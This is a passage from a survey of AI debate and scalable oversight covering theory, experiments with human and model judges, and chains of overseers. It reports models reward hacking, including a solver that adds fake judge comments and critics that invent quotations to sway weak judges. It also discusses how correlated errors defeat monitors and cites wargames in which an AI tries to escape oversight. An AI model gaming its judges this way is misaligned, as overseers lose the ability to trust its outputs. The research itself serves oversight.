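The proof of soundness guarantees less than a final judge would want. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^89 for 99.

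The guarantee is also an average over many questions. Under the theorem's assumptions, a system that does as well as possible in these debates will answer nearly all questions correctly, but it may still get particular ones wrong. That may be good enough for training a system that answers millions of questions, but it is less reassuring for a judge who has to make one irreversible decision about mosquitoes.

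### Sixty-six papers or fifty

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose guarantee holds for every question. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't have to know which are false or even estimate how likely they are.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random will expose a lie about one time in four, so a few random checks are usually enough to catch her.

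If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie can turn a minority into a majority. A random check might then find the lie only one time in 50, and Bob must check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues also let Bob show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he does, Alice loses immediately, whether or not the claim is true.

They measure this sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ because it is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all its answers were wrong has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. When Alice claims 66 papers, any such set includes at least 17 of them, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or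 about 4. When Alice claims 50, any one of them could reverse the conclusion, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

Bob can also use the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate then moves to the chosen subclaim, which Alice has to support with further subclaims. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. If the original claim is false, this process exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

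Suppose every claim has 99 subclaims and there are three levels. To check the complete tree, a person would have to answer 99³ = 970,299 questions. In a debate, a person answers only one. If ρ is 4 at every level, each debate has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so the chance that 293 debates expose it at least once is at least 99%.

| What Alice says at each level | ρ | ρ³ |
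|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims are true, and the conclusion needs 50 | about 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims are true, and the conclusion needs 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims are true, and the conclusion needs all of them | 99 | 970,299 |

Many safety claims are like the last row. Ruling out most of the ways a plan could cause a disaster does not make it safe. If any one of 99 possible disasters would make the mosquito release unacceptable, the argument for the release has a ρ of 99, and random checks save nothing. Alice would need a different argument, in which several independent pieces of evidence rule out each disaster, and such an argument may not exist.

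Telling the truth is the best strategy for both debaters here, whatever the other does. A truthful Alice always wins if she can find an argument with a low enough ρ and answer all its subclaims. But in prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on Alice's.

### Why a better set of rules would not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better on the same argument. If the sensitivity at every step is at least ρ, any reliable method must ask Ω(ρ^d) questions, which means at least some fixed fraction of ρ^d. A checker must ask at least 100,000 questions to be right 90% of the time about a three-level argument in which each conclusion rests on 50 of 99 papers.

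The checker in this proof can see the whole tree of subclaims and has help from an honest Bob. But there is always some set of answers that the checker is unlikely to ask about and that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. If they were different and Alice behaved the same way, the checker would probably not notice.

This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which people answer only a constant number of questions, because the lower bound also counts Bob's predictions of what a person would say. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob makes those predictions while searching the whole argument for a mistake, so Bob does work that people would otherwise do.

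The proof treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theory of debate has done. Improving on ρ^d therefore requires either knowing something about how the judge's answers relate to one another or using the debaters' own abilities in some way that the proof doesn't cover. For ordinary computations, access to the program makes much stronger methods possible. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt those methods to people, because that would require reading the code of human judgement.

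*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that if the answers in the box follow a simple enough mathematical formula, a polynomial of low degree, the judge needs only one question and one AI system instead of two. The paper suggests using this for databases, which people can convert into that form. Nobody has shown that human judgement has a comparable structure.

Chen and colleagues also need only one system if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. The judge can then check a sample of the answers. This avoids two assumptions about debate that they consider doubtful: that both systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. But like the other methods, it excludes arguments whose conclusion depends on every answer, because a sample can miss a wrong one.

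Some delicate arguments may not need a human judge. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, so its ρ is high, but a proof checker can examine every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write Lean proofs for their mathematical subclaims and debate only the less exact ones. It is an open question whether the claims that matter can be divided this way.

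### Correct answers to the smallest questions

All these methods eventually require a person to answer a question, and the theorems define the correct answer as the one the person gives. But real people make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the true claims that reached them, an Alice who always told the truth would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates in the example.

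The judge could allow for a few losses, but a truthful Alice would lose about three of 293 debates on average, and a lying Alice might lose only four or five. More debates would separate the two but would require more human work. Alice could also avoid the losses by predicting people's mistakes and repeating them. The rules would reward this, just as people's labels can reward a reporter that says what a person would conclude about the diamond in the vault.

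Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That removes scattered mistakes but not those that most people share. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes a debate from the larger computation it stands in for, which relies on people to answer its questions. Someone has to show that this computation would be safe with those people's answers, including the systematically wrong ones. The debate is only a way to find out, with less work, what the computation would conclude. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε, a number in Irving's assumption about the people.

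The theorems also assume that a question breaks down into smaller ones and that everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining the answers. Following the majority of papers is one such rule, but it can be a bad one. If all 66 papers rely on the same faulty survey, they provide little more evidence than one paper. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research is full of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A post about the paper says that debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

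Irving and colleagues raised a related worry in 2018. A person can check a step in a proof without understanding its terms if the step follows mechanically from statements both debaters accept. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules. A debater who needs such a concept has to persuade the judge that it is sound, which may be impossible.

Questions about values do not meet these conditions well. The question of whether to release the mosquitoes contains many smaller questions of fact, such as whether any bird depends on them for food. Once people have answered those, they still have to decide how much the survival of a species counts against human lives, which is no smaller a question than the original. They could split it into separate considerations, but their disagreement is about how to weigh those considerations.

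People may also answer a small question about values confidently and wrongly. If Americans of 1800 had judged a debate about the America of 2000, it might have come down to whether people of different races should be allowed to marry. Most would have said no, and a debater could have won by relying on that answer. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral views. They propose testing whether longer debates reduce such biases.

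Debate might still help to establish what people would say about values. In the caffeine example, Alice had to predict how many people would see a flaw in a study. She could also predict how many would accept the extinction of a mosquito species, and a survey could check her prediction. A country that had decided to settle the matter by majority opinion could then act on the result. Otherwise, a correct prediction that 70% of people approve would not establish whether they are right to approve.

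## Experiments in which people or weaker models judge stronger models

The theorems about debate assume perfect debaters and people who answer the smallest questions correctly. With real debaters and judges, debate has made judges more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. They mostly use questions with known answers so they can count the judge's mistakes.

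### The passage the judge could not read

Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate reading-comprehension questions, and one or two turns of argument did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and debate then beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that language models debating in this way could also help weaker judges, and that selecting for persuasive debaters helped the judges more. On tasks with no hidden text, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

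Experiments that hide the source passage from the judge make debate look more useful than it is. Suppose the judge must decide whether the butler in a story lied, and only the debaters have read the story. If one of them quotes the page where the butler admits it, the judge gets the answer right, but a search function might have done as well. Someone overseeing an advanced AI system may have every relevant document and still not see what follows from them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

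The comparison with consultancy could also make debate look better than it is. Experimenters often told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong. A judge who always believed the consultant would then be right half the time. If the consultant could pick its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. Some judges are nearly that trusting. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalls a model that agreed with the AI arguing before it about 90% of the time.

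In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, Michael and a colleague then trained language models to win debates. This made judges significantly more accurate, which earlier attempts to train debaters had not done. According to Michael, debate was the only method they tested in which a stronger debater clearly led to a more accurate judge.

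### Judges who started from a false belief

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements instead of using a hidden passage. The pairs, each with one true and one false statement, covered ten scientific and technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each participant first said what they believed about the topic in general, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief.

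The participants then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, the participants chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words and had no information about the judge's beliefs.

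The five experiments included 507 people. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
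| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The 57.6% result is modest, since guessing gives 50%, and it means 53 of the 92 judges were right. Guessing would have got 46 right on average, and 53 or more about 9% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that people who have read a debate do better than guessing. The improvement is significant because the judges started well below 50%.

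The debates did move people in the right direction. Nineteen judges switched from the false statement to the true one (35% of those who had been wrong), and four switched the other way (11% of those who had been right). If the debates had merely confused people, the two shares should have been similar, as they were in consultancy, where 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one.

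The comparison between the two methods is less certain, because the consultancy group started ten points higher. The groups were also small enough that, if both methods were equally good, chance would produce a final gap of at least nine points about a quarter of the time.

A final judge would need to be right much more often than 57.6% of the time. At that accuracy, acting on a verdict does more good than harm on average only if a wrong approval does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Judges could improve on this by deciding only when they are sure. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But they made up little more than a quarter of the judges.

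Judges' confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy after consultancy than after debate. After consultancy, confidence rose on average from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

Accuracy improved most among people who started from the false general belief, rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half. Among the others, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own after the correction, so the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of judge benefits more.

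### Juries

Judge hacking occurs when an AI system wins a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. In a theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might prevent this.

The voting results in the table seem to support juries, but the researchers formed the groups only afterwards, from people who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 61.3% of the time, close to the 62.5% in the table. By the same calculation, a jury of 101 would be right about 94% of the time.

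But a large jury is only this good if its members are usually right. After the debate, groups were right 83.3% of the time if most members had started from the true general belief, and 41.7% if most had started from the false one. If 101 people are each right 44.4% of the time, their majority is right only about 13% of the time, so adding jurors makes a shared misconception more likely to win. A system that can predict what most people wrongly believe could choose arguments that rely on those beliefs.

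In another experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy didn't improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When each person instead deliberated with two language models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. These are some of the results for models that had no instructions about what to believe:

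| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these models had probably seen the facts in training, so a debate could add little information and might lead them to abandon a correct answer. The accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell from fairly good to slightly worse than guessing. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

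The researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs, to imitate people who have them. Debate helped some of these models, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while copies of it instructed to hold true beliefs improved slightly. The researchers asked each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if it met strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may therefore have only been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

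Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in. In three-judge panels of identical models, judges told the truth gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than judges told a falsehood gave up a wrong one (17.7%). In panels of seven that mixed models and personalities, the wrong minorities gave in more often, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or of personalities was responsible.

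*SLMJury* (2026) found almost no benefit from juries of small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The best models mostly made the same mistakes, so a majority vote rarely corrected them.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person can seem to oversee an AI system well while adding very little. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which a simple way of supervising a language model had seemed to help. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

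Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 80% of the time on easy and hard questions alike. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, together they are right on 30% + 0.7 × 80% = 86% of the questions, which is better than either alone. But the person corrects the model only on questions they could have answered without it. Once the model also gets all of those questions right, the person catches none of its remaining mistakes.

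Researching questions they can't answer may not make people better judges. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after doing research on the internet, even when the answers were wrong. This happened in both the control group and the group that used the method under test.

One possible reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and give too little attention to evidence against it. Someone who has just read a fluent answer about a drug's side effects will probably search for those side effects and find pages that mention them. According to the same version, the judge in an ideal debate would have no prior opinion and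 would not know which side the untrusted model favours.

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods and found no overall advantage for either. They add that this is only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. But their study offers a useful way to test any method with a human judge, which is to compare it with simply believing the machine. Giving the judge the machine's explanations may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

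### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of reward for training. A proposer model proposed a solution to a problem, and a critic model said whether it agreed. A judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. Neither model had to defend an answer it thought was false, and the judge could see the whole problem. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

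They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The last column shows the change in the judge's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
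| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but still became a much better judge with a critic's help. The critic could point to a place where the solution contradicted the examples, and the judge could check that place without solving the puzzle. A weaker model can judge a stronger one only because checking is easier than finding.

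The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked much less once they had the critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarize. These two conditions are a plausible explanation, not an established rule, because there were only five pairings and the benefits were limited to the most capable models. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

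Where the critic helped, it cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable in training than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. A single critique gave almost the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

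### Training debaters to win

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, debaters learn which arguments work on that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended.) The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

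Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake comments from the judge to its solutions, doing so about 90% of the time after 30% of training and nearly always after 60%. The judge's own assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then trained the same model to play both the solver and a critic, with the critic earning whatever reward the solver lost. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. The gain was small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. That stability matters because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

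The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

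The critic learned to quibble even with a word limit. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the solver lost, so by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

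Another of their experiments bears directly on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They rewarded a critic for labelling solutions correctly, and it learned to do so, but when they then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Learning to identify the correct verdict was apparently easier than learning to persuade a weak judge to accept it.

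Other experiments leave it unclear how dependable debate training is. Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They note that the model in that work, unlike theirs, could solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. But Gould and colleagues (2026), who picked the best of many attempts as a substitute for training, found that improving the critic added little.

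In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested games in which a prover makes claims and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. The trained players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

Human judges are also vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Kenton and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who showed that training on human feedback can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Zhou's model, which learned to approve its own wrong answers, is an extreme case of this. After such training, a high approval rate from people may mean that the system has improved or that it has learned what people fail to notice.

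### Letting the debaters agree

Debate rewards persuasion, so some researchers have looked for methods that don't. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two AI consultants with different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the judge decides after seeing the whole exchange. On expert-level questions, weaker models acting as judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with an ordinary debate.

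The method works partly by leaving the judge less to do. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematical model, the judge almost always accepts an answer the consultants agree on, so the judge's ability matters little if they usually agree. This helps when the consultants are honest, as the paper assumes, but if they agree on something false, the judge will almost certainly approve it.

Zhang and colleagues have the judge do more of the work. For example, a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts asks for the details of one randomly chosen requirement at a time. The organizer rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it after enough successes. No one has yet tested this with human judges. In simulations where one language model questioned another, the answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.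 The questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told the other model to defend.

The theorems about debate depend on people's judgements of single steps in an argument, which may be less reliable than they look. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People sometimes flagged invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

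### Stronger debaters and questions without an answer key

None of these experiments tests people against a system that is far more capable than they are in every relevant way. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew more about the ten topics than its judges did, but nobody had trained it to deceive them, and it defended whichever statement the researchers assigned. The questions were also simple enough that anyone could look up the answers. The results therefore show how people do against ordinary arguments for a falsehood. A final judge would have to withstand the most misleading argument that a much stronger system could find, and these experiments don't test that.

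Experimenters could widen the gap between judge and debaters and still check the judge's verdicts. AI systems have proved theorems that few people understand, and proof checkers have confirmed the proofs. Researchers could have two AI systems debate whether such a theorem or a slightly altered version of it is true, in front of a mathematician who has not seen the proof. The debaters would know much more than the mathematician, and the proof checker would supply the right answer. Success would not show that the method works in fields where arguments don't break down into definite steps.

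Much of what people want from AI systems is less definite. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent, which should write code that not only passes its tests but that others can maintain. Experienced programmers often agree about maintainability, so researchers could use their opinion as a rough answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no objective answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or arguments that merely sound plausible.

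Questions of value have no agreed correct answers. If an experiment found that a debate raised the share of people who approve of exterminating a mosquito species from 40% to 60%, it would show that the debate changed minds, but not whether it changed them for the better. Carro and colleagues left such questions out for this reason.

Researchers could still look for signs that a verdict about values is unreliable by having the two debaters swap sides and repeat the debate with new judges. If the same debater won both times, the verdicts would depend on who was arguing and not on the case for or against extinction. If the same side won, its arguments might be better, or they might appeal to a prejudice that most of the judges share.

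## Chains in which each AI system oversees a stronger one

A person who can't judge a very capable AI system may still be able to judge one that is only slightly more capable than they are. That system could then oversee a stronger one, and so on. Suppose a biologist tests an AI assistant until she trusts its judgement about insects and genes. The assistant then tests a better one, and the fifth system in the chain evaluates the plan to release altered mosquitoes. The biologist never has to understand the plan, because each system is supposed to apply her standards. Researchers call this nested scalable oversight, or bootstrapping. Unlike iterated amplification, which involves a person in every round, it needs a person only at the first step.

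### Multiplying the links

The chain works only if every link holds. If each of five links holds with probability 0.9, and they fail independently, all five hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Ten such links all hold about 35% of the time. For a five-link chain to hold 99% of the time, each link must hold about 99.8% of the time.

This assumes that nobody corrects a failure in the chain. A later overseer might notice that an earlier one was fooled. But if a system with bad aims is approved, it becomes an overseer itself and has a reason to approve others like it.

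For a given error rate per link, the chain holds more often when the links fail in the same cases. If each of the five links fails in 10% of cases, the chain holds 90% of the time when all the failures coincide, but only 50% of the time when no two links fail in the same case. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the same upper figure of 90% for answers that a model assembles from several parts.

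Shared errors do their damage when people try to strengthen a link by adding a second overseer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two overseers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose every link has two overseers that each miss 10% of failures, and the links are otherwise independent:

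| Correlation between the two overseers | Chance that a link fails | Chance that five links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 85% |
| 1 | 10% | 59% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found between the written verdicts of pairs of language models. Studies of other tasks have found higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

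Choosing the two overseers from different model families helps only slightly, if at all. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal states, both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the states, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The problem may also grow as the models in the chain get stronger, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

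A model may also be too lenient towards a successor that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to their own. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

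People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both overseers to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both overseers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses the error when both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each overseer's answers are then consistent.

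### From a skill gap to a chance of winning

The figure of 0.9 was only an assumption. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a link would hold. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger adversary that tries to get past it, and they rate both sides with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. An overseer with rating G beats an adversary with rating A with probability

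1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees wins 50% of the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. To win 90% of the time, the overseer would have to be rated about 382 points higher.

A less capable overseer can have the higher rating because these ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They modelled how skill at a game depends on general capability as a rising line between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a player isn't capable enough to play at all, like a toddler at chess. On the upper one, nobody can play any better, as in noughts and crosses, where two superintelligent players would always draw.

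A test of this used a simple game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed both plateaus and the line between them. The upper plateau helps a weak overseer that can reach it, because additional strength then gives the adversary no further advantage.

### Choosing the number of steps

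Suppose that in some game an overseer is 400 points ahead of an equally capable adversary, and that each point of general capability adds one point of skill on either side. The first overseer has to deal, eventually, with a system 800 points more capable than itself. If a chain divides this gap into n equal steps, the overseer's lead at each step is 400 − 800/n points. The chance that the whole chain holds is the chance of winning one step, raised to the power n:

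| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 133 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |

Using more steps makes each one smaller and easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail. Here, the best number of steps is four. Engels and colleagues find the best number the same way, by calculating the result for every number of steps from 1 to 20.

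Dividing the gap into smaller steps doesn't help if an overseer and an adversary of equal ability are equally likely to win. Against a system 400 points stronger, oversight then succeeds 9% of the time in one step, but only 6% in two steps of 200 points. Even a tiny step would succeed only about half the time, and every step in the chain has to succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. So the method depends on finding kinds of oversight in which the overseer usually beats an adversary of its own ability.

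### Mafia, debate, backdoors and wargames

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, five players try to identify a sixth who is secretly working against them. In debate, a judge decides between two debaters. In backdoor code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In wargames, one model plays an AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates.

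The estimates below are for a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Which side gained more from general capability | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games mainly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Its estimated success rate levels off at about 50% as the gap between the overseer and the stronger system grows. In the other games, success is close to zero by a gap of about 1,000 points, according to the blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. For comparison, the paper cites a US standard for nuclear reactors that allows less than one damaged core in 10,000 years.

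The researchers calculated these figures from single games rather than from a full chain. They fitted lines to the ratings and multiplied the resulting probabilities, which assumes that one step doesn't affect the next. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points (1,103 to 1,377), so the estimates for a gap of 400 extend the lines beyond the data.

The games also leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The adversaries misbehaved because they were instructed to, and their backdoors were simpler than real ones. Most importantly, beating an adversary doesn't make it trustworthy, and each system in the chain must be trustworthy enough to oversee the next. The games don't test whether winning would produce such a system.

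### When the weaker model is the teacher

A weak overseer can also help train the stronger system. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will infer the intended task from the labels and do it better than the weaker model.

Teaching a stronger system is different from judging its proposals. A teacher who is wrong about 40% of examples may still produce a student who is nearly always right, while a judge with the same error rate gives the wrong verdict on 40% of proposals. However, a teacher has no control over what the student does after training, and cannot refuse a bad proposal when it arrives, as a judge can.

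Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

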